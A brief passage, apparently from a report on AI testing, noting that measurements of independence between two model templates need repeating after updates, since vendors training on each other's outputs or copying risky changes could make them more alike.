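Testers would need to repeat these measurements after major updates. Two templates that are independent now could become more alike if their vendors train on each other's outputs or if competition leads both to adopt the same risky change.
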